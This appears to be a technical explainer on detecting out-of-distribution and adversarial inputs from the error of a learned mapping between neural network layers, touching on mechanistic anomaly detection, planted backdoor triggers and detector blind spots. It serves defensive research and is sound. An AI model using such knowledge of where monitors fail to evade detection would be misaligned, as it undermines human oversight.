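# Detecting unusual inputs from the error of a learned mapping between neural network layers

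## What the detector measures and the concepts it rests on

A neural network is a program that learns from examples how to turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. It will produce an output for almost any input, even one quite unlike those it learned from, and often nothing in the output shows that something has gone wrong. Engineers therefore run separate programs called detectors alongside networks to score each input and flag the ones that seem unusual.

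One family of detectors learns, on normal data, to predict a later intermediate result of the network's calculation from an earlier one, and flags an input when the prediction error is large. *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2024) describes one for image, video and audio models. It is meant to catch adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered very slightly so that the network gets them wrong.

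### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network computes in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list, called its activations, for the next layer or the output. Treating the activations as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number, lets us measure how far apart two inputs are at that layer. In an image classifier, the last layers produce a feature vector for each image and then a probability for each label. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector per token, so its activations at a layer form a table with one row per token.

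Most current language models, and many image models, are transformers, and the way their layers connect affects how easy the prediction is. In a classical feed-forward network, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, each layer replaces the result of the layer before. A transformer layer adds to it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is that layer's own calculation. The running total is the residual stream. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) traces the name to the fact that each layer adds to its input and does not replace it. (The formula leaves out layer normalization, a rescaling step, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also does for simplicity.)

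Applying the formula repeatedly, from an earlier layer $s$ to a later layer $t$, gives

$$h_t = h_s + \sum_{\ell=s+1}^{t} F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

The later vector $h_t$ is the earlier vector $h_s$ plus whatever the layers in between have added, so a copy of $h_s$ may already be a partly correct prediction of $h_t$. The difference $h_t - h_s$ is the drift between the two layers. It is the change in activations for that input, and computing it doesn't require a fitted mapping.

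### What counts as unusual

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same kind of data as a reference set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) uses CIFAR-10 as a reference set. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. A photograph of a butterfly is OOD because none of the ten classes covers it, which is called semantic shift. A badly corrupted photograph of a cat is also OOD, even though "cat" is still the right label, and this is called covariate shift. Whether an input is OOD depends on the reference set, so when Jaziri and colleagues train a model on butterflies instead, the CIFAR photographs become OOD.

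*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) provides an example in text, a guardrail model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. The prompts in its original training set are the reference. A prompt that uses a style of attack absent from that set would be OOD, and the guardrail's classification of it would deserve less trust.

Building a detector requires a reference set, called the trusted set. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) define it as a set of samples on which the model is known to behave normally. Their defender receives a finished model, knows nothing about how it was trained, and must work out what "normal" means from these samples alone.

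### The method in three steps

1. Pick an earlier layer (the source layer) and a later one (the target layer), run the network on the trusted set, and record the activations of both layers for every example.
2. Fit a function $g$, the layer mapping, which takes the source-layer activations and predicts the target-layer activations as closely as it can on the trusted set.
3. For each new input $x$, compute the mapping residual $r(x) = h_t(x) - g(h_s(x))$, the actual target activations minus the predicted ones, and flag the input if the residual is large.

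Mumcu and Yilmaz used a small neural network as the mapping. It predicts the feature vector from portions of several early layers. They set the threshold at a chosen percentile of the errors on clean inputs. Much of the method's appeal is that fitting it uses no adversarial examples, so the builder does not have to know in advance what an attack will look like.

Suppose each layer has only one number, and that on the trusted set the source value runs from 0 to 5 and the target value is always close to twice the source. The fitted mapping then doubles the source. A new input with source 3 and target 6.1 has a mapping residual of 0.1 and passes. An input with source 2 and target 9 has ordinary values in each layer, but the mapping predicts a target of 4, so the residual is 5 and the detector flags the input. An input with source 40 and target 80 is far outside the trusted set, yet its residual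 is zero. If the true relationship curved somewhere above 5, an input with source 40 would have a large residual only because the mapping was fitted without data in that range.

### Why the prediction should fail

The layer mapping summarizes how the network normally gets from one layer to the other. If an input triggers processing that no trusted example triggered, the mapping does not capture it, so the prediction should be inaccurate.

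Mumcu and Yilmaz explain why adversarial examples increase the mapping's error. The attacker keeps the change to the image small but needs a large change in the output, so the effect of the attack has to grow through the layers, from a very small change in early activations to a large one in late activations. A stable mapping gives similar predictions for similar source activations, so it still predicts roughly what it would have for the clean image, even though the actual target activations have changed.

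The argument also requires the attack to move the target activations far enough. Let $d$ be the distance by which the attack moves them, $\delta$ the distance by which it moves the mapping's prediction, and $e$ the mapping's error on the clean image. By the triangle inequality, the error on the attacked image is at least $d - \delta - e$, so it is certain to exceed the clean error only if $d > \delta + 2e$. The guarantee fails if the mapping fits badly (large $e$) or reacts strongly to small changes (large $\delta$). Mumcu and Yilmaz tested one image classifier under one attack and found larger errors on attacked images, as they expected. But the proof covers only inputs that start out close to a normal one, and a butterfly may differ from the trusted set at the very first layer.

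A trained network is a fixed calculation, so the full set of source activations usually determines the target activations completely. A perfect layer mapping would reproduce the network's own layers between the two, and its residual would be zero on every input. The detector therefore depends on a mapping that is accurate on trusted data and less accurate elsewhere. A short forum post, *Train autoregressive network on activations, if predictions too far, then send warning*, proposes a closely related method and, for this reason, calls for an imitation that is less expressive than the original network and has different inductive biases (built-in leanings towards some solutions over others).

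A large mapping residual shows that the simplified mapping poorly matches the real network on that input. Abnormal processing is one possible cause, but the hypothesis that it is the usual cause needs testing for each detector.

### Other things with the name "residual"

*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes a residual connection as a bypass around each block of a transformer, and the residual stream as all of these bypasses taken together. Both are part of the network with or without a detector, and neither is related to prediction error.

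The reconstruction error of an autoencoder is easy to confuse with the mapping residual. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input, usually through a compressed version. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) trains a separate one at each of several hidden layers. *MaRS* (2026) likewise rebuilds a feature vector $z$ as $\hat z$ and scores the difference $z - \hat z$. This is also "actual minus predicted", but both terms belong to the same layer, so the error can show that the activations at that layer are unusual but not that they fail to follow from the activations at an earlier layer. In the toy case, an autoencoder at either layer would miss the input with source 2 and target 9, because both values are common in the trusted set.

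*ViM* (2022), a widely used detector for image classifiers, also computes its residual from a single layer. Normal feature vectors vary a great deal along some directions, the main principal components, and very little along the rest. ViM's residual is the part of a feature vector that lies outside the main components. The detector rescales the length of this residual and appends it to the classifier's outputs as if it were the score of one more class. For feature vectors of 2,048 numbers or more, *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) keeps 1,000 main components.

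*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) reports that reconstruction- and residual-based scores mostly perform best on fine-tuned vision transformers. Although their names overlap with those used for layer-mapping errors, these scores use the features of a single layer, so the finding is not evidence for detectors that map between layers.

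### Mahalanobis distance

Many detectors need to say how far a vector lies from a cloud of normal ones. Ordinary distance treats every direction alike, which is a poor fit for activations that vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the normal vectors and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of $\Sigma$ gives less weight to differences along directions where normal data vary more.

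If two activations each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, they usually rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both about 2.8 from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 2.1 and 8.9. The point (2, 2) follows the normal pattern with somewhat large values. The point (2, −2) has a much larger Mahalanobis distance because one activation is high while the other is low, which breaks that pattern.

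The formula is a standard tool in this field. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses it as an anomaly score for language models. AdaptiveGuard computes one distance to the mean of the safe prompts and one to the mean of the unsafe prompts, and keeps the smaller. *TrustMix* (2026) averages the distance over several layers and reports a better OOD signal than the last layer alone gives. A detector that uses layer mappings can apply the formula to the source-layer activations or to the mapping residual. The first gives the source distance, which measures how far the input lies from normal data before the mapping is applied. The second is one way to turn a vector of errors into a single score.

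### Measuring how well a detector works

A detector gives each input a score and flags those above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of OOD inputs that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of ID inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes the detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area equals the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. If four ID inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 5, and four OOD inputs score 4, 6, 7 and 8, the OOD input scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.94.

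Someone running a detector also wants to know how many false alarms it raises at a usable threshold. The false positive rate at 95% detection is the share of ID inputs flagged when the threshold is set to flag 95% of OOD inputs. Suppose this rate is 10% and one input in a thousand is OOD. Out of a million inputs, the detector flags 950 of the 1,000 OOD ones along with 99,900 ID ones. An AUROC does not show this because it does not depend on how rare OOD inputs are. Many papers on OOD detection count ID inputs as the positives, so their "FPR95" is instead the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID when 95% of ID inputs are accepted.

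### Unusual inputs and unusual computation

A good AUROC on OOD data supports the claim that a detector finds unusual inputs. People who propose layer mappings often hope that the detector also finds unusual computation, where the network produces its output by a mechanism it does not normally use. This aim is called mechanistic anomaly detection. The Alignment Research Center's essay *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* points out that unusual inputs and unusual computation can each occur without the other. A model may process an innocuous input in an anomalous way, and it "might behave normally even on outliers".

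Lyons Keenan and colleagues give an example of unusual computation behind an ordinary output. An image classifier can answer "airplane" because it has detected the features of an airplane, or because the picture contains a checkerboard pattern that triggers a planted backdoor. Jaziri and colleagues describe a different mismatch, between how images look and the activations they cause. Adversarial images look almost identical to normal ones but cause drastically different activations, while images with a few added black pixels look plainly odd but change the activations very little.

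A detector can score well by responding to something other than the behavior it is meant to detect. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) worked with language models trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained Bob. The detector was meant to detect use of the faulty rule, but every trusted prompt contained "Alice", so it could do well by detecting only that the name was missing. When they replaced the two names with 32 and tested on names that had not been used to fit the detector, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance did better only on modular addition and much worse on many other tasks, so part of the earlier success probably came from the names.

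Claims about computation are also harder to make precise. Erik acknowledges in the forum post *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that researchers have no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the group's new methods for examining mechanisms consistently beat baselines that look only at activations. Those methods were not layer mappings, but the result is a reason to ask for evidence before accepting the stronger claim about computation.

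A layer mapping has two confounds, which are simpler properties of the input that could produce the same result. The first is drift. If activations change more between the two layers on OOD inputs than on ID inputs, the score may be high even if the fitted mapping contributes nothing. The second is source distance. If an input is already far from the trusted set at the source layer, the mapping has to extrapolate and may predict poorly even if the network processes the input normally from there on.

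## Choosing the layers and fitting the mapping

The simplest layer mapping is linear. It multiplies the source activations by a weight matrix and adds a constant vector, the intercept. A builder can calculate the best weights directly from averages over the trusted set, without step-by-step training. Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025) give the solution in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, but they use it to make language models faster by replacing some attention layers, which bring in information from other tokens, with linear ones.

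### The least-squares mapping

Let $x$ be the source-layer activations and $y$ the target-layer activations. The mapping is $g(x) = Wx + b$, and least squares picks the $W$ and $b$ that minimize the average squared length of the mapping residual on the trusted set:

$$L(W,b) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - Wx - b \rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $b = \mathbb{E}[y] - W\,\mathbb{E}[x]$, so the mapping predicts the average target for the average source. Substituting this into $L$ leaves only the deviations from the averages, $\tilde x = x - \mathbb{E}[x]$ and $\tilde y = y - \mathbb{E}[y]$. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero then gives $W C_{xx} = C_{yx}$, and therefore

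$$W = C_{yx}\,C_{xx}^{-1}$$

Here $C_{xx} = \mathbb{E}[\tilde x \tilde x^\top]$ is the covariance matrix of the source activations, and $C_{yx} = \mathbb{E}[\tilde y \tilde x^\top]$ contains the covariance of each target activation with each source activation. The residual is therefore uncorrelated with every source activation on the data used for the fit. Any remaining relationship between the residual and the source activations is nonlinear, and no other linear weights can remove it.

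Suppose each layer has one number, the network computes $y = x^2$, and trusted inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The covariance of $y$ with $x$ and the variance of $x$ are both 1/12, so $W = 1$ and $b = 1/3 - 1/2 = -1/6$. The residual is at most 1/6 in size on the trusted range. At $x = 3$, the network outputs 9 and the mapping predicts about 2.8, so the residual is about 6.2.

### Ridge regularization

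Real activations often hardly vary along some directions. Inverting $C_{xx}$ divides by those tiny variances, and the weights there become large and depend mostly on noise. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda \lVert W \rVert_F^2$ to the loss, where $\lVert W \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. The derivative gains a term $2\lambda W$, so the condition becomes $W(C_{xx} + \lambda I) = C_{yx}$ and the solution is

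$$W_\lambda = C_{yx}\,(C_{xx} + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

The intercept formula stays the same under ridge regression. Ridge multiplies the least-squares weights along each principal direction of the source data by $v/(v+\lambda)$, where $v$ is the variance in that direction. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a direction with variance 1 keeps 99% of its weight and a direction with variance 0.0001 keeps about 1%. The usual way to choose $\lambda$ is to try several values and keep the one with the smallest error on trusted data left out of the fit.

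The penalty also affects how the detector responds to unusual inputs, such as one that lies far out along a direction in which the trusted data hardly varied. Without ridge, large and nearly arbitrary weights can produce a large error whatever the network does with the input. With ridge, the prediction barely moves, but in a residual stream the network carries most of the displacement forward to the target layer, so the error is again large. Ridge can instead be used to predict the drift $y - x$, with $x$ then added back. A strong penalty then pulls the mapping towards a copy of the source, and the error towards the drift minus its average.

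### How much data the fit needs

If both layers have 4,096 activations, $W$ has $4{,}096^2 = 16{,}777{,}216$ weights and $b$ has 4,096. Each target activation has its own regression with 4,097 coefficients. With 4,097 examples or fewer, least squares can usually fit every target exactly, including its noise. The residuals on those examples are then zero and provide no information about new inputs.

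A larger trusted set narrows the gap only gradually. In the textbook case, the true relationship is linear with independent noise, and the source activations are normally distributed. With $p$ coefficients per target activation and $n$ examples, the average squared residual is roughly $(1 - p/n)$ times the noise variance on the fitting data and $1/(1 - p/n)$ times the noise variance on new data. At $n = 2p$, about 8,200 examples here, the average squared residual is about four times as large on new normal inputs as on the fitting examples. At $n = 10p$ the factor is still about 1.2. Calibrating a detector on residuals from the fitting data will therefore cause too many false alarms, so the residuals must come from trusted examples held out of the fit.

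A language model supplies one example per token, so examples are plentiful, but tokens from the same document resemble one another. The held-out set should consist of whole documents, because a random split of tokens would put very similar examples in both the training and held-out sets. In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by taking one random token from each sentence. They fitted linear mappings between every pair of layers in GPT-2 and BERT on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and measured the error on 3,000 others. Their GPT-2 had layers 1,600 wide, so they had between five and six examples for each coefficient used to predict a given output coordinate.

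Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Erdogan and colleagues report about 26 seconds per layer for a language model with 8 billion parameters and about six minutes per layer for one with 405 billion.

### Low-rank mappings and small networks

A low-rank mapping needs fewer coefficients because $W$ is the product $AB$, where $A$ has only $r$ columns and $B$ only $r$ rows. With $r = 64$ and layers 4,096 wide, this takes 524,288 coefficients, about 3% of the number in an unrestricted $W$. The best such mapping can be computed directly by projecting the ordinary least-squares predictions onto their top $r$ principal components.

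In a residual stream, the low-rank restriction suits the drift better than the whole target, because copying the source already requires full rank. The mapping is then $g(x) = x + ABx + b$. If the restriction applies to the whole target, the mapping predicts only a constant in directions outside the low-rank subspace, and any variation there becomes part of the residual. The detector then partly duplicates single-layer methods. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020), for example, fits a low-dimensional subspace to the normal features of each layer and scores an input by its reconstruction error.

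A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that alternates linear steps with a simple nonlinear function, so it can also fit curved relationships. *FATE* (Wang, 2026) uses MLPs as layer mappings to find defects in photographs of industrial products. Each has three layers and a hidden width of 512, and adds a learned multiple of the source to its output, $g(x) = \text{MLP}(x) + \alpha x$. Between layers 1,024 wide, a network of this shape has about 1.3 million weights, compared with 1.05 million for a full linear mapping. Even a small MLP can therefore need as much data as a linear mapping, and its weights cannot be calculated directly.

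### Transcoders

Each transformer block contains an attention sublayer and then an MLP sublayer. A transcoder is a wide network trained to reproduce the output of an MLP sublayer from its input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad T(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

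ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $z$ usually has far more entries than $x$, and training minimizes $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - T(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z \rVert_1$. The second term penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $z$, which pushes most of them to zero. Dunefsky and colleagues wanted each remaining entry to correspond to a pattern that people can recognize, and one entry responded to European surnames, mostly Polish ones. A detector could use the transcoder's error as a mapping residual, with the sublayer's input as the source and its output as the target.

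This sparsity limits accuracy. If only $k$ entries of $z$ are active, the transcoder behaves near that input like a linear mapping of rank at most $k$, whereas the real sublayer behaves like one of much higher rank. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore add an affine path, which is a full linear mapping with an intercept, and call the result a skip transcoder:

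$$T(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. With 32 of 32,768 entries active, replacing the original sublayer in Pythia-160M, a small language model, with a plain transcoder raised the model's prediction loss by 1.23%, compared with 0.73% for a skip transcoder. Adding the identity matrix to $W_{\text{skip}}$ turns the skip transcoder into a mapping from the residual stream before the sublayer to the residual stream after it.

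Paulo and colleagues trained their transcoders on 8 billion tokens of general text. Few people building a detector have a trusted set that large, and fitting the mapping to general text instead makes nearly all text count as normal. For layers of width 4,096, a transcoder with 32,768 entries has about 268 million weights, sixteen times as many as the full linear mapping.

### Why any error remains

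More capacity makes the mapping more accurate on trusted data, but it can also make the detector useless, because a perfect mapping has no residual on any input. A mapping with the same architecture as the layers in between would be perfect if it had the same weights, provided that no connection bypasses the source layer and the network adds no random noise. In the example with $y = x^2$, if the builder fits a quadratic function instead of a straight line, least squares finds $x^2$ exactly, and the residual at $x = 3$ drops from 6.2 to zero.

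To see where a residual can come from, let $H$ be the complete set of source activations and $F$ the network's own function, so that $y = F(H)$. The mapping receives $x$, which may be only part of $H$. Let $m(x)$ be the average target among trusted inputs with the same $x$. No function of $x$ has a smaller mean squared error on the trusted data than this average. The residual then splits in two:

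$$y - g(x) = \underbrace{\big[m(x) - g(x)\big]}_{\text{poor fit}} + \underbrace{\big[F(H) - m(x)\big]}_{\text{missing information}}$$

On trusted data, the average squared length of the residual is the sum of the average squared lengths of its two parts, the error from missing information and the error from poor fit. More capacity and more data can reduce only the error from poor fit. If the mapping receives all of $H$, no information is missing, so any residual can come only from poor fit.

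Least squares fits the mapping only to normal data. The mapping's predictions for other inputs depend on its form, the penalty, and how the trusted set constrains it. The error is therefore not guaranteed to be large on the unusual inputs the detector is meant to catch.

### Mappings that take one token at a time

Yom Din and colleagues, Erdogan and colleagues and Wang all fit mappings that take the activations of one token (for Wang, one patch of an image) and predict the activations of the same token at the target layer. The network itself uses more than that. In the usual design, Dunefsky and colleagues write the calculation for token $i$ in one block as

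$$h_i^{\text{mid}} = h_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} \text{attn}(h_i;\, h_1, \dots, h_i), \qquad h_i^{\text{new}} = h_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(h_i^{\text{mid}})$$

A block's attention step uses the current token and all earlier ones, while its MLP step uses only the current token. A transcoder, which predicts the MLP step's output from its input, therefore receives everything that determines its target. A single-token mapping across the whole block is missing the earlier tokens that attention uses. If two prompts have the same source vector at their last token but differ earlier, the mapping predicts the same target for both, though the real targets can differ. This adds to the mapping's error even on ordinary text.

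Some attention layers can be replaced with linear functions of a single token with little loss in performance. In Mistral-7B, a language model with 32 attention layers, Erdogan and colleagues replaced the eight that were easiest to approximate this way, and the average score on eight benchmarks fell from 70.2 to 70.0. With sixteen layers replaced, it fell to 58.8. Yom Din and colleagues also found that linear replacement did the least harm in GPT-2 when applied to attention. In such layers the residual on normal inputs should be small, so an unusual effect of the earlier tokens might stand out. That makes these layers good candidates for a detector, but neither group tested unusual inputs.

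A mapping could instead take the activations of all tokens, but it would need more coefficients and could imitate the network more closely. Averaging the activations over all tokens before the fit takes less computation but discards information, because two texts can have the same average source vector and different average targets. For images, Wang points out that a mapping applied to each patch separately cannot model how information flows between patches. Its residual mostly reflects local mismatches, which makes it suitable for detecting scratches and flaws in texture.

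### Mappings from deep to shallow

The source layer can also come after the target layer, so that the mapping predicts shallow activations from deep ones. The network itself does not compute in this direction, and the deep activations may not determine the shallow ones. If many different shallow activations lead to nearly the same deep ones, the best prediction is their average, and the residual contains the detail that distinguishes them. This part of the residual belongs to the missing-information term, so a better mapping does not remove it.

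Wang uses DINOv2, an image model with 24 blocks. Its deepest blocks describe the overall content of a picture but respond weakly to small local changes. On photographs of cables, the effective number of directions in which the activations vary falls from 34.5 at block 14 to 10.7 at block 23. Wang therefore maps from a deep block to a middle one. The mapping predicts the activations that a normal cable would produce in the middle block, and a defect appears in the residual because the deep block contains little information about it.

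In a test on four product categories, Wang's full set of eight mappings reached an AUROC of 0.990. The six deep-to-shallow mappings alone reached 0.987, and the two shallow-to-deep mappings alone reached 0.966. Moving the targets to deep blocks that respond poorly to defects lowered the AUROC to 0.939. The comparison of directions is not quite fair because one group has three times as many mappings. All of these results come from single training runs, but the drop from badly placed targets is larger and more convincing than the difference between directions.

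The error in predicting a shallow layer from a deep one gives little evidence of unusual computation. It measures detail in the shallow layer that cannot be predicted from the deep layer, and that detail may be unusual even if the network processes the image normally.

### A mapping can match the outputs by other means

A mapping can have a very small residual and still calculate its prediction differently from the network. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a network that outputs the absolute value of each number in a list. The network needs two units per number, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and a transcoder trained on varied data recovers almost exactly those units.

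Olah then repeated one data point, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, until it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a unit that responds to this point and produces its whole output, and the units for the three separate positions stopped responding to it. The original network does not treat the point specially. The memorizing unit appears only when the data contain repeats and the training penalizes active units, because one active unit can then replace three.

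A simplified version of such a transcoder shows how it could cause a false alarm in a detector. The inputs contain no negative numbers, so the correct output equals the input. The memorizing unit adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ to each of the first three outputs. The separate unit for position 1 is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2/2 - x_3/2)$, with matching units for positions 2 and 3. The inputs (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) both give exactly the right output. The input (1, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), a large residual that comes entirely from the shortcut in the mapping, since the network has done nothing unusual.

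Olah's proposed remedy adds a penalty for differences between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the original layer. A Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes how each output responds to a small change in each input. The penalty removed the memorizing unit in the toy model, though Olah calls the work very preliminary and expects that a perfect match may not be desirable in real models. In a detector, the penalty should reduce false alarms of the kind just described. But it also makes the mapping follow the network more closely around the trusted data, so the detector could miss some unusual inputs, because it works only where the two disagree.

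### Do intermediate layers carry a signal?

A layer mapping is worth fitting only if the chosen layers respond differently to OOD inputs. In *Mysteries of the Deep* (NeurIPS 2025), Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues looked for such differences in seven types of image model. They passed the activations of intermediate layers through the model's final output step and used the confidence of the resulting classification as the score. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as ID data and four other image collections as OOD data.

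A single intermediate layer rarely did better than the last one. Averaging the scores of several layers helped, mainly in versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Three to six layers worked best. In one version (ViT-B/16), averaging cut the share of OOD images accepted as normal from 42.3% to 30.7%, at a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, and raised the AUROC from 0.908 to 0.935. That share fell from 57.3% to 25.5% for images of textures, but rose from 37.4% to 45.6% for one collection of scenes. In a larger version of CLIP, the average hardly changed.

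Meza De la Jara and colleagues select the layers automatically, by finding the combination whose scores on ID data are most concentrated. Random selection did about as well on average, though its results varied more, so much of the benefit may come from combining layers. Guglielmo and Masana (2025) add in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the results can depend on whether the shift is semantic or covariate. These findings are a good reason to try several pairs of layers. But both papers score the layers separately, so they don't test whether the relationship between two layers reveals anything that each layer alone does not.

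### Capacity, distance and direction

The table lists the main choices. Most of the warning signs appear in held-out trusted data, but detecting a few of them requires some clearly unusual examples.

| Choice | In its favor | Sign of a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Low capacity | Few coefficients to fit, and little ability to imitate the network everywhere | Normal residuals are almost as large as the target's own variation |
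| High capacity | Follows curved relationships, so normal residuals are small | Held-out residuals far exceed those on the fitting data, or residuals stay small even on plainly unusual inputs |
| Nearby layers | Accurate predictions, so small deviations stand out | The mapping predicts hardly better than a copy of the source |
| Distant layers | More computation in which the effect of an attack can grow | Normal residuals are large and vary widely between inputs |
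| Shallow to deep | Follows the network's own calculation | Residuals stay small on known defects because the target layer does not respond to them |
| Deep to shallow | Exposes detail that the deep layer has lost | Normal inputs with a lot of fine detail get high scores |

A useful measure of fit is $r^2$, the share of the target's variance that the mapping predicts on held-out data. It needs to be compared with the $r^2$ from simply copying the source layer's activations, because in a residual stream a copy may also score well. Yom Din and colleagues made this comparison for every pair of layers and found that the fitted mapping consistently did better. In BERT, copying failed completely between most layers. Their $r^2$ is an unweighted average over all target activations. Another option is to divide the total squared error by the total variance, but a few activations with very large variance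 can dominate that result, so it is safer to calculate both.

Erdogan and colleagues propose ranking layers before fitting a mapping, using canonical correlation analysis. This finds pairs of directions, one in the source layer and one in the target layer, whose values are as strongly correlated as possible. If the two layers have the same width and these correlations are $\rho_i$, the squared error of the best linear mapping, divided by the target's total variance, is at most $\sum_i (1 - \rho_i^2)$. This bound is very loose. If all 4,096 correlations were 0.99, it would be about 82, while the actual error would be about 0.02. The bound can help rank candidate layers, but it does not estimate the size of the residual.

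A mapping may also generalize too well to reveal unusual inputs. Yom Din and colleagues used mappings fitted on Wikipedia to predict the model's output on news sentences, and the reverse. Averaged over layers, accuracy changed by about 1% or less in BERT and fell by 5.5% to 8% in GPT-2. This helps with their goal of reading predictions from early layers, but the mapping's error might differ too little between news and Wikipedia for a detector to tell them apart. However, the experiment measured agreement on predicted words, not the size of the residuals.

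Choosing the pair of layers with the highest AUROC on an OOD set fits the detector to that set, so an undistorted evaluation needs a different one. Wang avoids this by choosing layers from normal images only, based on where the activations of neighboring blocks differ sharply.

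## Turning the error into a score and a threshold

A fitted mapping gives one residual vector per token or image patch for each pair of layers. To flag an input, the detector reduces these vectors to a single score and compares it with a threshold. Each step of the reduction discards information, so two detectors with the same mapping can rank the same inputs differently if they compute the score differently.

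### Scoring one residual

Let $y$ be the actual target activations, $\hat y$ the mapping's prediction and $r = y - \hat y$ the residual. Let $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ be the mean and covariance matrix of the residuals on trusted data held out of the fit. These are the usual scores:

| Score | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $\lVert r \rVert^2$ | How large the error normally is in each direction |
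| Relative error | $\lVert r \rVert^2 / \lVert y \rVert^2$ | The absolute size of the error, as well as its normal size in each direction |
| Cosine error | $1 - \dfrac{y \cdot \hat y}{\lVert y \rVert\,\lVert \hat y \rVert}$ | Any difference in length between $y$ and $\hat y$ |
| Mahalanobis distance | $\sqrt{(r-\mu_r)^\top \Sigma_r^{-1} (r-\mu_r)}$ | Anything about normal residuals beyond their mean and covariance |

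Suppose the mapping predicts (3, 4) for two inputs. The first input's actual activations are (6, 8), which point in the predicted direction but are twice as long as predicted. The second input's are (4, 3), which have the predicted length but point in a different direction. The squared errors are 25 and 2, the relative errors are 0.25 and 0.08, and the cosine errors are 0 and 0.04. The second input scores as more unusual only under the cosine error.

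Relative error is useful when some tokens have much longer activation vectors than others. But if an input makes $y$ extremely long, the denominator grows with the error and the score settles near 1. Cosine error works poorly when all activations share a large constant component, because every cosine is then close to 1, so it is better to subtract the trusted mean from both vectors first. *DiFA* (Qian, Weng and colleagues, 2026), a detector for unusual words in text, adds the squared error to a multiple of the cosine error. The multiplier needs tuning for each layer because squared error, unlike cosine error, depends on the scale of the activations.

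A more serious problem with squared error is that it can rank an ordinary residual above an unusual one when normal errors are much larger in some directions than in others. Suppose the normal residuals have mean zero and two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 0.01, so typical errors are about 10 and 0.1. The residual (10, 0) is then an ordinary error in a direction that the mapping predicts badly, while (0, 1) is ten times the usual error in a direction that it predicts well. Their lengths are 10 and 1, so squared error ranks the first as more unusual. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives scaled lengths of 1 and 10, which reverses the ranking.

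The Mahalanobis distance also does this scaling for correlated coordinates, but it needs a good estimate of $\Sigma_r$. For a target layer with 4,096 activations, this matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With fewer held-out examples than activations, the estimate has no inverse. The usual fix is to add a constant $\gamma$ to every variance, and the choice of $\gamma$ can change the ranking. In the example, $\gamma = 0.1$ gives scaled lengths of about 1 and 3. At $\gamma = 1$ the two residuals tie, and any larger value ranks them in the order of their plain lengths.

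Scaling can also change what the score measures. If the target layer hardly varies along some direction on trusted data, the mapping predicts an almost constant value in that direction and the residuals there are tiny. The Mahalanobis distance then amplifies any movement in that direction, so an input may score high only because its target activations are unusual, without breaking any relationship between the two layers.

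### The evidence from MaRS

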